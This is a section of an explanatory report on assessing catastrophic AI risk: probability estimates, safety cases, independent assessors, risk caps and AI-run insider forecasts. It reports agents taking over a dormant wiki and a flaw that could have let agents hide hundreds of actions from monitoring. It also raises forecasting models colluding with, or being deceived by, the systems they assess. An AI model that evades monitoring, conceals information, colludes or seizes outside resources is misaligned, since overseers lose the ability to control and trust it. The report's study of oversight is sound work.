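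Accuracy matters most for estimates of catastrophic risk, but these are hard to score because there are no past catastrophes to check them against. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Scores on more frequent events help only if people who predict those events well also predict catastrophes well.

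People can also repeat precise figures without their caveats. As an illustration, AI Futures Project gave a 75% chance of an AI takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors enforced a limit on risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) fitted an economic model to these numbers and calculated that the risk would fall to 5.8% if companies coordinated on the share of computing power they give to research. Gan clearly states that the inputs are illustrative, and gets 3.8% when the starting figure is 25% instead of 75%. But a reader who saw only the 5.8% would greatly overestimate how much anyone knows about the risk. Wide ranges would prevent this misunderstanding, but a range from 0.01% to 10% cannot show whether a model meets a 1% limit.

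The objection that developers assess their own products applies to verbal ratings as well as numerical estimates, but multiplying estimates compounds small biases. Suppose a developer multiplies six uncertain factors and sets each one 30% too low. No single value looks unreasonable, yet the product is about 12% (0.7⁶) of what it should be. Outsiders can at least inspect the six values if the developer publishes them.

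A developer also controls much of the evidence. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. In one, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. If developers decide which events count as incidents, they also influence the incident rates used in a risk model. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, but said they did not show how often the misbehaviour occurred, so analysts could not calculate rates from them.

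The same problem affects measures of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes an OpenAI proposal that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI suggests measuring that level partly by how well a model predicts text. It has published scores for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

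### Refusing and approving

An incomplete risk assessment can support refusing a release more readily than approving one, because leaving out scenarios makes the total risk too low, provided the other estimates are correct. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of losing over $1 billion. If the listed scenarios alone come to 0.5%, missing ones can only raise the total, so the regulator should refuse the release. But if the listed scenarios come to 0.01%, the missing ones might still push the total over the limit.

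This reasoning fails if analysts have overestimated the scenarios they did list. SaferAI's models, for example, assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. If safeguards would in fact stop 90% of the attacks, the 0.5% falls to 0.05% and the AI model may be acceptable after all. What an estimate can support depends on how the analysts built it:

| Estimates for the listed scenarios | Important scenarios missing? | Total above the limit | Total below the limit |
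|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Yes | Supports refusal | Inconclusive |
| Too high | No | Inconclusive | Supports approval |
| Too high | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Current AI risk models may well belong in the bottom row. Conservative assumptions do not reliably make up for missing scenarios, because nobody knows which error is larger.

Analysts could account for uncertain values and missing scenarios by calculating the risk twice. First, they would use the lowest defensible values and only the listed scenarios. If the result was still above the limit, the case for refusing release would be strong. Then they would use cautious values and add an allowance for missing scenarios. A result below the limit would support approval. If the limit fell between the two results, the developer would need better evidence or stronger safeguards.

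The allowance is the hardest part of the calculation, so the asymmetry remains even with this method. Past lists could provide a rough guide. If three of the next ten serious incidents were missing from developers' published lists, the listed scenarios would cover about 70% of incidents, and analysts could divide their total by 0.7. But a list that covers most ordinary incidents might miss a much larger share of catastrophes.

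A mistaken refusal is often easier to correct than a mistaken release, which is another reason to demand more evidence for approval. But refusal has drawbacks, including the loss of the model's benefits. It also does not prevent harm during testing, as the July incident showed.

### An assessment beside fixed safeguards

Nuclear regulators do not rely on the total alone, and the FAA adds fixed rules to its probability limits, such as the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face incident, concluding that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This rule does not depend on an estimate of how likely a particular model is to misuse a connection.

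OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, including sandboxes, monitoring and training models to behave as intended. An assessment can help show whether these layers fail independently. Suppose there are four layers, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats all of them, the chance that all four fail rises to about 1 in 100.

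Such flaws are a realistic concern. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

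A PRA used this way can be valuable even if its total risk estimate is badly wrong. The *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, identified the causes that later combined at Three Mile Island. But fixing safeguards does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody still has to judge that before a release, with or without a numerical estimate.

### Evidence inside a safety case

In a safety case, a developer gives its reasons for believing a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and backs each with evidence. An independent party usually reviews the document, and a regulator or company board uses it to make a decision. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. British nuclear regulators introduced formal safety cases in 1965.

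In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues set the 1 in 10 million limit as the objective. They argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm, citing capability tests, reports from outsiders hired to attack it, and consultations with experts. They allow for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. A PRA could supply part of the evidence, while other parts of the argument addressed what nobody could quantify.

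Meeting the numerical objective would require very high confidence in the safety argument. Suppose that, if the argument were wrong, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people would be 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is wrong would then have to be below 1 in 10,000. Capability tests and expert opinion cannot support that much confidence. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only to show what a safety case looks like, and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

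Critics say safety cases give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", where writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do. They think AI researchers focus too much on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. On this view, a safety case for an AI model should begin before training and continue until the company withdraws the model.

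OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

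The proposed guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's use inside the company or by the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do, automatic pauses when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour, and limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested before training must stop. These measures resemble fixed safeguards more than a numerical limit on risk.

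A requirement for evidence also needs to specify how much evidence is enough. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Outsiders could not tell from that phrase what result would allow the run to start. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review both before a model moved from research to internal use and before its release. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This arrangement is less independent than the outside review Buhl and colleagues describe.

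### Outside estimators and a cap on risk

AI Futures Project proposes having independent assessors estimate the risk instead of the developer. The government would appoint several assessors and give them the same access to each company that its employees have. They would forecast the risk from the company's work over a coming period, because it would be too late to act after an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their forecasts, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a cap.

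Companies could meet the cap in whatever way cost them least. For example, a company might choose a less efficient type of AI that is easier to monitor, or speed up when it had strong evidence of safety. The group also suggests a cruder rule that would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Auditors could check those shares more easily than a forecast, but a company would get no credit for making its models safer in other ways.

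As in the earlier attack example, the choice of average could decide the result. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, the mean of 1.2% exceeds a 1% cap but the median of 0.5% does not. A company near the cap would have a strong reason to discredit or replace the most worried assessor.

AI Futures Project expects such pressure and admits it is hard to build an institution that can resist it. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule on computing power. The scheme also needs assessors who can produce good estimates. METR has published a risk report on several companies, but the report contains no quantitative estimates.

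A cap would also have to apply to every company. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slowed to the pace that would be best for all three together, total risk would fall only 27% as much as it would if all three slowed. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for external auditors, but it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results.

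### Forecasts from inside the companies

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models do the forecasting. A government agency or its contractor would run several different models with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the company went ahead with its plans. If the probability rose above a set level, the company would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

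Each question would be as precise as a betting-market contract. In Abaluck's example, the forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that the model contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. A question defined by its outcome covers every route to that outcome, including routes nobody has described. This partly addresses the problem of missing scenarios, although the forecasters still have to judge how much those routes add to the probability.

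The models would also forecast more frequent events, such as minor security incidents and unreleased models' scores, so that people could check the forecasts' accuracy. According to Abaluck, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He would add forecasts from superforecasters until the models matched them. Access to internal information might give the models an advantage, but he says researchers still need to test this.

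The forecasting models might cooperate with the AI systems they were assessing, or those systems might hide information from them. Abaluck suggests using models from several sources, keeping their identities secret from the companies, and punishing concealment severely. He does not expect these measures to prevent all evasion.

Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate probabilities, but this can understate the total risk. If ten independent disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, the headline figure would be 1%, although the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. He says a 10% risk of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold to further research.

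A high forecast could justify a pause even if the forecasters had overlooked some dangers. Letting a company resume work is harder to justify, because a low forecast could mean either that the danger had passed or that the forecasters had missed it. Abaluck would therefore require both an extensive audit during the pause and a lower forecast before work could resume.
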